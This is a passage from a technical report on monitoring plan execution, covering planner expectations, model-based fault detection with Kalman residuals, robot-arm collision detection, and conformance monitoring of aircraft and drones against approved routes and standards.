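Immediate expectations take the least work to check, but they miss the open drain because P does not need the drain to be shut. The controller would discover the problem only at S. State expectations catch every discrepancy that the model covers, but they require watching every fact and raise alarms about lamps. Informed expectations miss the drain because no step in the plan shut it. They can also raise needless alarms. For example, if somebody closes the inlet valve after S, this undoes the effect of O, even though the plan would close the valve next anyway. Regression expectations need a goal and a model of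 all the remaining steps, and they miss the battery problem until there is too little charge to finish.

*Monitoring GDA Agent's Expectations Generated from Durative Effects* reports a simulated test of these differences. A rover had to light three beacons on a 10-by-10 grid. After each time step, the rover had a 2% chance of being damaged, which made it use more fuel until it was repaired and could also make it lose the separate fuel for the beacons. Across 200 trials, rovers with informed expectations failed 27% of the time, typically because they tried to light a beacon without enough beacon fuel. Rovers with regression expectations always completed the plan but used the most fuel, because they did not detect the damage until it threatened the goal. Rovers with goldilocks expectations completed every plan and used the least fuel.

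In a second simulation, a camera had to follow a moving object. All the agents succeeded, and those using regression expectations again used the most energy and those using goldilocks expectations the least. The results for immediate expectations are harder to interpret, because the paper defines them as preconditions only, yet says that they revealed the damage because they monitored effects. The test did not include state expectations, so it does not measure how many needless alarms they would cause.

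Even a useful check may cost more than it saves. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* treats each check as a decision that depends on how likely the precondition is to fail, how much would be lost by acting after it has failed, and how good the best alternative plan is. If the drain is open in one fill out of 100 and filling with an open drain costs $500, checking the drain is worth up to about $5 per fill, assuming that the check is reliable and shutting the drain costs nothing.

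### Whether the plan is still the best one

A plan can still work after a change but no longer be the best choice. Suppose an agent must buy goods at one of two markets. A round trip to market A costs 10 and each item there costs 5, while market B's costs are 20 and 3. For four items, A is cheaper (30 against 32). If the order grows to eight items, B is cheaper (44 against 50). A kernel check would not detect that A is no longer the better choice, because the agent can still buy everything there.

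Fritz and McIlraith extended the monitor to such cases. They were motivated partly by robot football, in which a robot observes the field about ten times a second and must decide each time whether to plan again. Their planner keeps the alternatives it rejected. For each step of the chosen plan, it stores a formula for the cost of the remaining steps, formulas for the costs of the alternatives, and the conditions under which each alternative is possible. All of these refer to facts the agent can check at that step.

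When something unexpected happens, the monitor lists the facts that have changed and recalculates only the formulas that mention them. A price change at a third market that no stored plan uses has no effect. If an alternative is now possible and appears cheaper than the current plan, the monitor calls for a new plan.

Fritz and McIlraith tested the method on 2,574 simulated changes to shopping problems of this kind. In 545 of them (21%), the monitor didn't need to recalculate any formula. It kept the current plan in 1,785 cases, found that the plan no longer worked in 105, and triggered replanning in the other 684 because another plan might be better. In 340 of those 684, the old plan was still the best.

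The old plan was still the best in 2,125 cases, and the monitor raised a false alarm in 340 of them, or 16%. About 57% of its alarms were real. Fritz and McIlraith proved that any plan the monitor keeps is still optimal according to the model, so the miss rate was zero. The false alarms occur because most of the stored alternatives are unfinished plans whose estimated total cost is never higher than the true cost, so an alternative can look better than it is. Removing these errors would take further planning, which the monitor is meant to avoid. On average, the monitor was 209 times as fast as planning again, and it was slower in only eight cases.

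The test changed one fact at a time, and changed numbers by at most 50%, so the proportions would probably differ in a real warehouse or factory. The method also requires access to the planner's rejected alternatives, which an outside observer usually lacks. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) describes how to monitor an agent by observing its actions. After each action, the observer estimates the agent's distance to the goal and to landmarks, which are states that every successful plan must pass through. Actions that bring the agent no closer are probably not part of an optimal plan.

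### What the model and the plan leave out

All of these guarantees depend on the action model. Suppose the tank has a vent that must be open during filling, or pressure will build up. If the description of S does not list "vent open" as a precondition, no kernel contains it and the monitor never checks it. The tank can then burst even though the controller followed the rule. Livingstone's "unknown" mode partly remedies this by allowing for failures that nobody described, but only in modeled components and only when a sensor reading looks wrong.

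Robot builders still disagree about how serious this problem is. In *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, Wertheim and Brafman (2025) reviewed current systems, many of which still replan after an unexpected observation. They argued that the effort of writing models is manageable, because many users can share one model of a skill such as opening a door, and because language models are increasingly able to draft such models. They were more concerned that no formal model can capture everything that matters in the real world, and hoped that replanning would compensate for inaccuracies. Replanning helps when an omission causes a visible failure, but it would not help with the vent, because nothing looks wrong until the pressure is dangerous. Some newer robots learn preconditions and effects from data, so what their models omit depends on what the data contain.

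A second weakness is that even with a perfect model, the monitor would miss damage that doesn't affect the plan. Fikes and colleagues designed the triangle table to separate an action's important effects from its side effects, and by "important" they meant useful to the plan. If the pump's seal leaks solvent onto the floor while the level rises normally, every condition the plan needs is still true, so the monitor ignores the leak as it does the broken lamp. Regression expectations missed damage in the rover experiment for the same reason.

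Repairs can also take a system outside its approved plan. If the inlet valve jams, a planner might fill the tank through a pipe that nobody has approved for this liquid. PLANEX would classify this as a success. A monitor that compared the executed steps with the approved plan would flag it, but would also flag the harmless repetition of O.

One answer is to state separately what must never happen. *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty, 2008) describes software that lets engineers write formulas for how a system and its surroundings should behave over time, then checks those formulas during execution. For the tank, the formulas could require that the floor stays dry whenever the pump is running and that the liquid enters only through the approved pipe. A hazard study could supply many of these formulas. They would cover the leak and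 the unapproved pipe if somebody had thought of these dangers and installed sensors that could detect them.

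## Comparing a machine with a model of itself, 1971 to 2017

Livingstone's predictions were qualitative, so it could not have detected that a tank was filling at half the expected speed. Control engineers had been working on numerical predictions since about 1971, at first mainly for aircraft and spacecraft.

At that time the usual way to find a faulty sensor was to install several and compare them. With three sensors, a majority vote shows which one is wrong. *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (Chen, 1995) cites the flight controls of the Airbus A320 as an example of such duplication, and lists its drawbacks as extra equipment, maintenance costs and space.

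In the MIT doctoral thesis *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, Beard (1971) looked for a less wasteful arrangement. Three gyroscopes at right angles measure how a spacecraft rotates. A fourth parallel to one of them can replace only that one. If engineers mount it at a slant to all three, it can replace any of them, but a computer must then work out the missing measurement from the remaining readings.

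Beard applied the same idea to a whole machine. A computer gives a mathematical model the same commands as the real machine and calculates what the sensors should read. A difference between the calculated and actual readings suggests that something has failed, and the method works even if the machine has no duplicate parts to compare. Jones (1973) developed it further in a second MIT thesis. Alan Willsky soon had enough variants to review in *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975), published in a journal the following year.

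### The prediction and the test

Most of these methods start from a linear model like the one that Murguia and Ruths use:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + v(k)

y(k) = Hx(k) + w(k)

Here x is the state of the machine (for the tank, its level), u the commands, y the sensor readings, and k the number of the reading. The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one reading to the next, B describes the effect of the commands, and H describes what the sensors measure. The random terms v and w are disturbances and sensor noise.

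A computer could simply simulate the first equation, but an error in the starting level would then never disappear. An observer corrects the simulation after every reading:

x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + Kr(k), where r(k) = y(k) − Hx̂(k).

The gain K sets how far each residual r shifts the next prediction. A Kalman filter is an observer whose gain minimises the variance of the prediction error. Engineers call its residuals innovations, because they contain only what the filter could not predict from earlier readings.

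Even in a sound machine the residuals vary, with covariance matrix

Σ = HVHᵀ + W,

where V is the covariance of the error in the predicted state and W that of the sensor noise. The monitor combines all the residuals into one test value,

z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r,

and raises an alarm if z exceeds a threshold. With one sensor, z is the squared residual divided by its variance. If nothing is wrong and the noise follows a bell curve, z has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are sensors, m. Its mean is m and its variance 2m, and standard tables give the threshold for any false alarm rate.

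The matrix matters when residuals tend to move together. Suppose two level sensors have residuals with a variance of 1.25 cm² each and a covariance of 0.25 cm². If both read 2.3 cm high, z is 7.1. If one reads 2.3 cm high and the other 2.3 cm low, z is 10.6, because working sensors rarely disagree in this way. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold for two sensors is 9.21, so only the second case raises an alarm.

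Suppose one sensor reports the tank's level every minute, with an error whose standard deviation is 1 cm. As before, the pump adds 4 cm a minute and the open drain removes 2 cm. If random disturbances to the level have a variance of 0.05 cm² a minute, the Kalman gain settles at 0.2 and the variance of the residual at 1.25 cm². The 1% threshold for one sensor is 6.63, which corresponds to a residual of 2.9 cm in either direction.

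At minute 10 the model predicts 40.0 cm and the sensor reads 40.5 cm, so the residual is +0.5 cm. The pump is running, so the prediction for minute 11 is 40.0 + 4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 44.1 cm. But the drain opens just after minute 10, and the next reading is 42.0 cm. The residual is now −2.1 cm and z = 2.1²/1.25 = 3.5, which is still below the threshold, but z passes the threshold a minute later.

The table continues the calculation for two cases. In the first, the drain valve slips open without a command. In the second, the controller commands it to open, as in the record at the start of this report.

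| Minute | Measured level (cm) | Predicted, no drain command (cm) | z | Predicted, drain commanded (cm) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 0.2 | 40.0 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 42.0 | 44.1 | 3.5 | 42.1 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 44.6 | 47.7 | 7.6 | 44.1 | 0.2 |
| 13 | 46.1 | 51.1 | 19.7 | 46.2 | 0.0 |

The liquid behaves the same way in both versions. When the controller commands the drain to open, the model includes the command in its prediction, and the residual stays close to zero.

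### Obeying commands and following the plan

The method compares measurements with what the model predicts from the commands, and does not use the plan. It detects pumps, valves and sensors that malfunction, but not a wrong command that the machine carries out correctly. If the controller lets the pump run until the level reaches 0.86 m, the model also predicts 0.86 m.

This choice was deliberate, because Beard assumed that failures occur only in the machine and its sensors, and that the computer processing the data is completely reliable. There was therefore no reason to check the computer's decisions. The choice also has a practical advantage, since Chen points out that engineers who know the commands sent to the motors and valves don't need a model of the controller. This means the same monitor works for every plan.

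Sometimes engineers know only the target given to the controller, such as "hold the level at 0.80 m", so they must model the machine and its controller together. Chen warns that a good controller can hide a fault in this case. If a tank has a small leak and the controller keeps topping it up, the level stays at the target.

A monitor can also compare the measurements directly with the planned path. If y is the measured level, ŷ the level that the commands should have produced and y* the planned level, then

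y − y* = (y − ŷ) + (ŷ − y*).

The first bracket is how far the machine departed from its commands. The second is the difference between the controller's commands and the plan, and it includes ordinary tracking error, the lag and imprecision of any controller following a path. If the plan gives a level for every minute and the pump starts a minute late, the level is 4 cm below the planned path throughout the fill, although nothing is broken. A threshold high enough to allow this error will also miss a real fault of the same size. But only the second bracket shows the gap when the controller orders the pump to stop at 0.86 m.

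Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais (2019), in *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems*, dealt with tracking error by designing the controller and the monitor together. In their example, a controller for two connected tanks forecasts the levels several steps ahead and uses these forecasts as the reference path. It must then choose commands that keep the predicted levels within 0.01 units of that path, on a scale where the tanks overflow at 1. This keeps ordinary tracking error small, so a larger departure is suspicious, and a CUSUM adds up the departures. It also restricts the controller, which performs poorly if the band is very narrow, but a wide band weakens the monitor. Because the reference is the controller's own forecast, a badly chosen path would not raise an alarm.

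### Which part has failed

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the faulty part, a task that engineers call fault isolation. One way to do this is to calculate several residuals that respond to different faults. If the tank's inlet pipe has a flow meter, engineers can compare the pump command, the meter reading and the rise in level in pairs, which gives three residuals.

| Fault | Meter against command | Level against meter | Level against command |
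|---|---|---|---|
| Pump delivers too little | Responds | No response | Responds |
| Flow meter reads wrong | Responds | Responds | No response |
| Level sensor reads wrong | No response | Responds | Responds |
| Drain slips open | No response | Responds | Responds |

The first three faults each leave a different residual unchanged, so the pattern of residuals shows which fault occurred. The open drain produces the same pattern as a faulty level sensor. A second level sensor would distinguish the two.

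Chen shows that engineers can always use a linear model to design residuals that isolate sensor faults, but cannot always do so for faults in motors, pumps and valves. If two identical pumps feed the same pipe, for instance, engineers cannot tell from downstream measurements which one has weakened.

How a residual changes over time is also informative. The next table gives the Kalman filter's average residual, in centimetres, for two faults that look the same at first.

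| Reading after the fault | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor starts reading 2 cm low | −2.0 | −1.6 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Drain slips open | −2.0 | −3.6 | −4.9 | −5.9 | −6.7 |

The residuals in the worked example were −2.1, −3.1 and −5.0 cm, which fit the drain better. In *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, a report on work at MIT in 1975, Bueno, Chow and colleagues called such patterns failure signatures. Their program compared the recent residuals with the signature of each type of failure at each possible starting time and chose the best match. They tested it on a simplified model of the F-8 aircraft.

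Bueno and colleagues also saw that the false alarm and miss rates do not fully describe such a monitor. They added the probability of detecting one type of failure when another has occurred, and the probability of getting the time wrong. Both errors can lead to the wrong repair. For example, a crew might respond to a real alarm by replacing the level sensor when the actual fault is an open drain.

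The first row of the table also shows a weakness of observers. Because each residual corrects the next prediction, the sensor's error gradually enters the model. By the tenth reading the average residual is only 0.3 cm, although the sensor still reads 2 cm low and every fill will end 2 cm too high. Chen found the same effect in a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller balances upright. The same fault produced a lasting residual for two of the three sensors, but for the third the residual soon returned to zero while the fault remained. A monitor that waits for several alarms in a row before acting could miss such a fault.

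A stuck sensor is easier to detect while the tank is filling. The model keeps adding 4 cm a minute, so the residual grows towards −20 cm. Comparing the displayed level with the inflow in this way would have exposed the stuck display at Buncefield.

Beard designed a filter to preserve such information. A Kalman filter keeps all errors as small as possible, whereas the detection filter makes the errors from particular failures large and easy to recognise. Beard proved that engineers can build a filter to detect any single failure in the part of the system that the sensors can observe. If the sensors measure the entire state, one filter can provide information about all the sensors and all the devices that carry out commands.

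### When the model is wrong

No model is exact, and a residual does not show whether the machine or the model is at fault. Suppose the liquid is colder and thicker than usual, so the pump adds 3.6 cm a minute instead of 4. Nothing is broken, but the average residual drifts to −2 cm during the fill, and the false alarm rate per reading rises from 1% to about 22%. According to Chen, modelling errors like this can make a monitor useless. They are most troublesome for slowly developing faults, because they can hide the small effects of those faults.

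Raising the threshold for good would hide small faults even when the model is accurate. An adaptive threshold rises only when the commands make a large model error possible. If engineers know that the pump's output may be wrong by up to 10%, the error is at most 0.4 cm a minute while the pump runs and zero while it is off. The extra allowance T, in centimetres, follows the same dynamics as the residual:

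T(k+1) = 0.8T(k) + 0.4u(k),

where u is 1 if the pump is on and 0 if it is off. During a fill the threshold climbs from 2.9 cm towards 4.9 cm, and after the pump stops it falls back. A leak of 0.8 cm a minute, which produces an average residual of −4 cm, would usually raise an alarm in an idle tank but not during a fill. A fixed threshold of 4.9 cm would usually miss it at both times.

Chen does not consider adaptive thresholds a truly robust method, because they leave the effect of the model error in the residual. The alternative is to calculate a residual that the error does not affect. For instance, a residual that compares the level with the flow meter does not use the pump's expected output, so the thickness of the liquid does not affect it. But for the same reason, it cannot detect a weak pump. When a model error and a fault have the same effect, making a residual more robust to the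 error also makes it less sensitive to the fault.

More general methods remove the effect of a disturbance of unknown size if engineers know which parts of the state it affects. Chen observed that engineers do not know this for most practical systems, which is why few researchers had shown how to use the methods on real machines. In his thesis, he estimated the missing information from models and data, and reported that the resulting residuals detected small sensor faults in a simulated jet engine.

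The problem still shapes the field. In *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026) define a residual by two requirements. It must be zero when there is no fault or noise, whatever the disturbances and commands, and nonzero when there is a fault. They group methods by whether they use a perfect model, an imperfect model, or data instead of a model. They also describe active diagnosis, which gives the machine extra commands to make faults easier to see, as promising but underexplored. In the tank example, stopping the pump for a few minutes would distinguish thick liquid from an open drain, because the level would keep falling only if the drain were open. But the test interrupts the job, so the monitor itself causes a deviation from the plan.

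### Detecting collisions without touch sensors

Robot arms use this kind of residual to detect collisions with people. Covering an arm with touch sensors is expensive, and deviation from the planned path is a poor measure of contact force. When an arm meets an obstacle, its controller pushes harder to stay on the path, so the position error can remain small while the force becomes dangerous. For example, with a controller stiffness of 20 N/mm, a contact force of 100 N displaces the hand by only 5 mm.

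The obvious alternative is to calculate the force from the arm's equation of motion:

M(q)q̈ + N(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ + τₑ.

The joint angles are q, their velocities q̇ and their accelerations q̈. M describes the arm's inertia, N the forces that arise because its joints move together, and g gravity. The motors apply the torques τ, and a contact adds the unknown torques τₑ. Everything else is known or measurable, so subtraction would give τₑ.

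The difficulty is obtaining an accurate acceleration, q̈. Most arms measure only joint angles, so a computer would have to calculate q̈ from the differences between successive readings. If each angle may be wrong by up to 0.00001 radians and the readings are a millisecond apart, the calculated velocity may be wrong by up to 0.02 radians per second, which is tolerable, but the acceleration may be wrong by up to 40 radians per second squared, which would hide the signal.

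In the early 2000s the roboticists De Luca and Mattone avoided the problem by using the arm's generalised momentum, p = M(q)q̇, which depends only on angles and velocities. Differentiating p and inserting the equation of motion gives

ṗ = τ + τₑ + Nᵀq̇ − g.

This step uses the fact that, with a suitable choice of N, the rate of change of M equals N + Nᵀ. The acceleration has now disappeared from the right-hand side. The observer adds up the change in momentum that the known torques should have caused, and compares it with the actual change:

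r(t) = λ[p(t) − p(0) − ∫(τ + Nᵀq̇ − g + r)ds],

where the integral runs from 0 to t and λ is a gain. Differentiating this equation shows what r measures:

ṙ = λ(τₑ − r).

The residual therefore follows the contact torque with a short delay. A higher gain shortens the delay but lets through more noise.

If λ is 100 per second, the alarm threshold is 5 N·m, and a constant force suddenly acts on an arm at a point half a metre from the joint, the detection time is −ln(1 − 5/τₑ)/λ.

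| Contact force | Torque at the joint | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 N or less | 5 N·m or less | Never |
| 12 N | 6 N·m | 18 ms |
| 20 N | 10 N·m | 7 ms |
| 40 N | 20 N·m | 3 ms |
| 100 N | 50 N·m | 1 ms |

In a real collision, the force builds as the arm presses into the body. Suppose the robot's hand behaves like a 4 kg mass moving at 1 m/s, and the contact has a stiffness of 10 N/mm. The residual passes the threshold after about 5 ms, when the force is already 48 N. If the motors did nothing, the force would peak at 200 N after 31 ms. If they immediately braked with a force of 100 N at the hand, the peak would be about 144 N. Moving at a quarter of the speed would limit the peak to 50 N, even without detection. Fast detection therefore reduces the harm from a collision, but it does not make it safe for the arm to move at high speed.

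The residual also helps locate the contact. A force on the forearm creates torques at the shoulder and elbow but not at the wrist, so the last joint with a residual is usually the one just before the part that was hit. The exception is a force that passes through a joint's axis, which creates no torque at that joint.

Model error causes the same problem here as in the tank. A 1 kg tool missing from the model can add as much as 4.9 N·m at a distance of half a metre, which is almost enough to raise an alarm by itself. Gear friction and a weak motor also look like contact. De Luca and Mattone had first used the momentum residual to detect motor faults, which enter the equation in the same place as τₑ.

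### Choosing a reaction

The 2017 survey of robot collisions by Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer treats detection as one stage in a sequence. The robot must also locate the contact, estimate its force, judge whether it was accidental or intended, and react. These researchers and their colleagues developed reactions that range from mild to strong.

- The robot slows down along its planned path, or moves back along it.
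- It stops and holds its position.
- It gives up the path and only supports its own weight, so that a person can push it away.
- It actively moves away from the contact.

Stopping can be the wrong response, because an arm that has pinned somebody against a table maintains the pressure if it holds its position. To move away, the robot can use the residual r, which gives both the size and direction of the contact torque. The robot adds c times r to the torque that supports its weight. Once r matches τₑ, the total torque is (1 + c) times that of the contact, and the arm yields as if its inertia were 1 + c times smaller. With c = 3, a 4 kg hand would feel like 1 kg to a person pushing it.

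Some contacts are part of the job. An arm that presses a plug into a socket produces a residual when the plan requires one, and a person may take hold of an arm to guide it. The monitor therefore needs the plan, or some other information about what to expect, to decide which contacts require a reaction. The residual also does not indicate where the arm is going, so an arm that carries a blade accurately along the wrong path has a residual of zero until it touches something.

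## Aircraft and drones held to an approved route, 1990s to 2026

Air traffic controllers know where an aircraft is supposed to go, information that a robot's collision monitor lacks. Pilots under their control follow a clearance, which is an approved route, altitude or heading. Controllers rely on clearances to keep aircraft apart, so an aircraft that leaves its route may enter airspace cleared for another. Checking aircraft against their clearances is called conformance monitoring.

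### Fixed limits

Controllers see aircraft mainly as positions on a radar screen, so the simplest test of whether an aircraft is following its route is a limit on its distance from that route. In *Investigating Conformance Monitoring Issues in Air Traffic Control Using Fault Detection Approaches* (2003), Reynolds and Hansman at MIT reviewed the tools that applied such limits and calculated how long an aircraft would take to exceed each limit after turning 10° off a straight route at a typical speed.

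| Tool | Purpose | Limit to either side | Time to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision Runway Monitor | Protecting landings on parallel runways | 700 ft (0.2 km) | 25 s |
| URET | Predicting conflicts between routes | 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km) | 125 s |
| Host Computer System | Matching radar signals to flight plans | 8 nautical miles (15 km) | 390 s |

The Host Computer System's limit, which applied between 18,000 and 33,000 ft, was twice the width of a typical airway. One limit had to suit aircraft with very different navigation equipment. When an aircraft exceeded it, the main alert was that the aircraft's symbol changed from a diamond to a triangle. The altitude limits were much tighter, at 200 or 500 ft, because aircraft hold a level altitude more accurately than a track over the ground. The system did not check altitude during climbs and descents.

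Reynolds and Hansman found a published justification only for the runway monitor's limit. Its designers placed an empty strip, the No Transgression Zone, between the two approach paths. The monitor warns a controller when it predicts that an aircraft will enter the strip within 10 seconds, and again if it enters. A wider strip gives earlier warnings, but its edges lie closer to the approach paths, so normal wandering causes more false alarms.

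Researchers recorded more than 4,000 approaches at Memphis to measure how far aircraft normally wander off course. They also measured how long controllers took to react, how long the radio channel was busy and how long pilots took to turn away. Simulations then combined these delays to find sensors, strip widths and runway spacings that kept the collision risk to 4 in 100 million pairs of approaches, the estimated risk without the closer spacing that the monitor allows. Unlike the limits on a control chart, these widths and spacings also account for the time people need to prevent a collision.

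### Signals that change sooner

Distance from the route is a late sign of deviation. An aircraft that turns away banks first, then changes heading, and only later moves far from its route. Similarly, opening the drain in the tank example immediately halves the rate at which the level rises, but the level takes two minutes to fall 4 cm behind the plan. The faster signal can be noisier, as it is when acceleration is calculated from a robot arm's joint angles.

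Reynolds and Hansman (2002), in *Conformance Monitoring Approaches in Current and Future Air Traffic Control Environments*, treated a departure from a clearance as a fault and combined several signals into one residual:

R = (1/n) Σ |observed value − expected value| / limit.

The sum runs over n signals, and each limit is meant to contain 95% of normal variation. The limits were 0.5 nautical miles for position, 5° for the direction of travel, 10° for the bank angle and 10° for the autopilot's target direction. The monitor declared a departure when R exceeded 1.

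Suppose an aircraft is 0.1 nautical miles from its route and travelling 10° off the expected direction. R based on position alone is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Adding direction raises R to (0.2 + 2)/2 = 1.1, which is enough for an alarm.

In a simulation, an aircraft flew straight on where it should have turned. Richer signals revealed the error sooner.

| Signals | Time from expected turn to alarm |
|---|---|
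| Position | 23 s |
| Position, direction | 8 s |
| Position, direction, bank angle | 4 s |
| Position, target direction | Within 1 s |

More signals do not always help. In the example above, if the aircraft has levelled its wings on the wrong heading, its bank angle is as expected. Including bank angle reduces R to (0.2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 0.7 and cancels the alarm. Reynolds and Hansman also found that bank angle added noise, and that the target direction was useful only if the monitor had data on when the turn should begin. The simulation did not measure a false alarm rate.

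In a flight test in early 2003, a Boeing 737 followed its route for about ten minutes, turned 10° to the left until it was 3 nautical miles off the route, and then returned. Reynolds and Hansman counted readings from the first ten minutes that would have caused an alarm as false alarms, and considered thresholds at which the false alarm rate was close to zero. The monitor detected the turn in 5 to 15 seconds with data from the aircraft's own instruments, updated every second, and in 60 to 85 seconds with radar data, updated every 12 seconds. At 425 knots, an aircraft 10° off course moves 38 m sideways each second, so its distance from the route at detection would be up to about 0.6 km with instrument data and 2.3 to 3.2 km with radar data.

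Better measurements mattered more than extra signals. Even the slowest result with aircraft data was much faster than the fastest with radar. In normal flight, 95% of position errors were within 0.05 nautical miles for the aircraft data and 0.75 nautical miles for radar.

The false alarm rate is less certain than the delay. Ten minutes without a false alarm is consistent with a true rate of up to about 18 an hour at 95% confidence, even if false alarms occur independently. The limits used in the residual also came from those ten minutes, which favours the method. The fixed-limit tools were slower, but they had to work for many kinds of aircraft.

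### When the expected path is uncertain

Turns are harder to monitor because flight plans usually describe a route as straight lines, while aircraft round off the corners. When the monitor's model had sharp corners, the 737's normal turn required a threshold about ten times as high as in straight flight. Modelling the turn as an arc reduced this to about three times. A more detailed model might not have solved the problem, because the same aircraft followed noticeably different paths through the same turn on two flights. Adding direction and bank angle helped less in turns and sometimes made detection worse.

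Reynolds and Hansman proposed that aircraft also transmit the route programmed into their flight computers. If a pilot had entered the wrong waypoint, a monitor could find the error long before the aircraft made the wrong turn. This check compares the approved plan with the aircraft's own plan, so it needs no execution record. But it can mislead if the autopilot is not in a mode that follows the programmed route.

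A monitor can also calculate R for several possible routes to estimate what an aircraft is doing when it leaves its approved route. In the 2002 simulation, an aircraft turned a minute late. The monitor compared the approved route, continuing straight on, flying directly to a later waypoint, and a mistake seen in past flights, such as confusing waypoints with similar names. Continuing straight on fitted best when the aircraft did not turn on time, and the approved route fitted best again once it turned. Controllers need to distinguish a late turn from a missed one because they endanger different aircraft.

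Comparing an aircraft's assigned altitude with the wrong kind of altitude measurement can create an apparent deviation. During more than three hours of level flight, the 737's pressure altitude, which pilots use to follow a clearance, stayed within 50 ft of the assigned value. Its satellite-measured altitude differed from the pressure altitude by up to 350 ft, partly because air pressure varies from place to place. A monitor that compared satellite altitude with the assigned pressure altitude could therefore measure a deviation greater than URET's 300 ft limit while the aircraft was obeying its clearance.

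### Routes filed as volumes

The main technical standard for drone traffic management is ASTM's F3548, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). An operator files an "operational intent", which is one or more connected or overlapping volumes of airspace, each with a start and end time. A service supplier, usually a company's software, compares these volumes with those of other operators and accepts the intent only if there is no forbidden overlap.

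Operators must make the volumes large enough that the drone stays inside for at least a specified percentage of the flight time and does not leave too often. An operator can therefore meet the standard over time despite occasional exits, but each exit changes the status of the flight.

| Status | Meaning | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The supplier has checked and shared the volumes | The operator activates the flight |
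| Activated | The operator has started to use the volumes | The drone finishes, leaves its volumes or has an emergency |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its volumes, or its position reports have stopped for too long | It returns to Activated, or becomes Contingent |
| Contingent | The drone can no longer follow the filed plan | The operation can only end |
| Ended | The operation no longer uses the volumes | The supplier deletes them |

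A flight also becomes Nonconforming if the operator tries to activate it too early, too late or from the wrong place. If it stays Nonconforming beyond a time limit, the supplier changes its status to Contingent. Personnel can also declare a contingency without waiting for an alarm.

Suppose drone A leaves its volume near drone B. A's supplier adds a temporary volume covering the estimated area where A may fly, and sends it to B's supplier. B's supplier can request A's position, and B's operator decides whether to change course. F3548 does not prescribe how B should avoid a collision. If A returns, its supplier removes the temporary volume and restores the Activated status. If A cannot return, its supplier replaces all the old volumes with new ones covering its possible path.

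A loss of position reports counts as a deviation even if the drone is still on course. This is cautious, but it would cause constant alarms in places such as tunnels, so ASTM allows other approved methods, such as having a person watch the drone and report whether it stays within its volume.

### How wide to make a volume

ASTM describes a way to size the volumes from three errors: the difference between the intended and the programmed path, the drone's failure to follow the programmed path exactly, and the error in its measured position. Suppose the first is negligible. In light wind, the path-following error has a standard deviation of 4 m and the navigation error one of 3 m. If they are independent and follow bell curves, the drone's true distance from the centre line has a standard deviation of

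√(4² + 3²) = 5 m.

To contain the drone 95% of the time, the volume must extend 1.96 × 5 = 9.8 m to each side, making it about 20 m wide. If gusts increase the path-following error to 9 m, the combined standard deviation is 9.5 m, so the volume must be about 37 m wide.

The next table shows the trade-off for a drone flying at 15 m/s. The last column gives the time the drone would take to reach the edge from the centre line after turning 10° off course.

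| Width | Time outside, light wind | Time outside, gusty wind | Parallel volumes per km | Time to reach the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 32% | 60% | 100 | 1.9 s |
| 20 m | 4.6% | 29% | 50 | 3.8 s |
| 30 m | 0.3% | 11% | 33 | 5.8 s |
| 40 m | 0.006% | 3.5% | 25 | 7.7 s |
| 60 m | Almost none | 0.2% | 16 | 11.5 s |

Wider volumes reduce false alarms but leave room for fewer drones and delay detection of real departures. If the volumes touch, even a prompt alarm comes only once the drone has reached its neighbour's airspace. The runway monitor's empty strip avoids this but takes up more space.

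The monitor may also miss some departures because it depends on the drone's own position reports. If the drone steers by the same position measurements it reports, the reports include the 4 m path-following error but not the 3 m navigation error. In light wind, a drone in a 20 m volume would report being outside 1.2% of the time but would actually be outside 4.6% of the time. An attacker who falsified the drone's satellite signal could make this gap much larger.

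Wind also affects timing. In still air, a drone flying at 15 m/s reaches the end of a 3 km leg after 200 seconds. A 3 m/s tailwind shortens this to 167 seconds, and a 3 m/s headwind lengthens it to 250. The drone passes through the end of the leg in a moment, but the operator must reserve it for at least 83 seconds to cover both cases.

### Repeated departures

F3548 also requires suppliers of its strategic coordination service to track each operator's conformance over many flights. Frequent departures from the planned volumes may mean the operator drew them incorrectly, misjudged the drone's performance or used poor procedures. In the example, an operator who planned 20 m volumes for light wind but often flew in gusts would have many departures even if the drone was working properly. Wider volumes or a wind limit would help more than repairing the drone.

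This check matters because the safety case for the volumes depends on how often drones leave them. ASTM estimates from a model that planning flights without forbidden overlaps makes midair collisions about 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The model's main variables are how often drones leave their volumes or have emergencies, and the share of drones that take part in this planning.

### Legal requirements

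*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) covers drones in designated areas of the European Union called U-space airspace. Before each flight, an operator must obtain an authorisation that states how far the drone may deviate from the planned flight. An operator who cannot stay within these limits must request a new authorisation.

Article 13 describes a conformance monitoring service that alerts the operator when the drone exceeds a threshold. When the service detects a deviation from the authorisation, the provider must also alert nearby drone operators, other providers in the same airspace and the relevant air traffic control units, which must acknowledge the alert. But each member state decides, from a risk assessment, whether to require this service in a given area. Flight authorisation is mandatory throughout U-space airspace, so an operator can be legally required to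 stay within thresholds that no monitoring service checks.

Providers may also change an authorisation during the flight, for example because of an emergency involving a crewed aircraft. A drone that keeps to its original route may then deviate from its current authorisation, so a monitor needs the latest version of the plan.

F3548 is one possible way to meet the European requirements, according to ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*. The planned revision would allow more flexibility where regulators permit overlapping volumes and cover priority and negotiation between operators.

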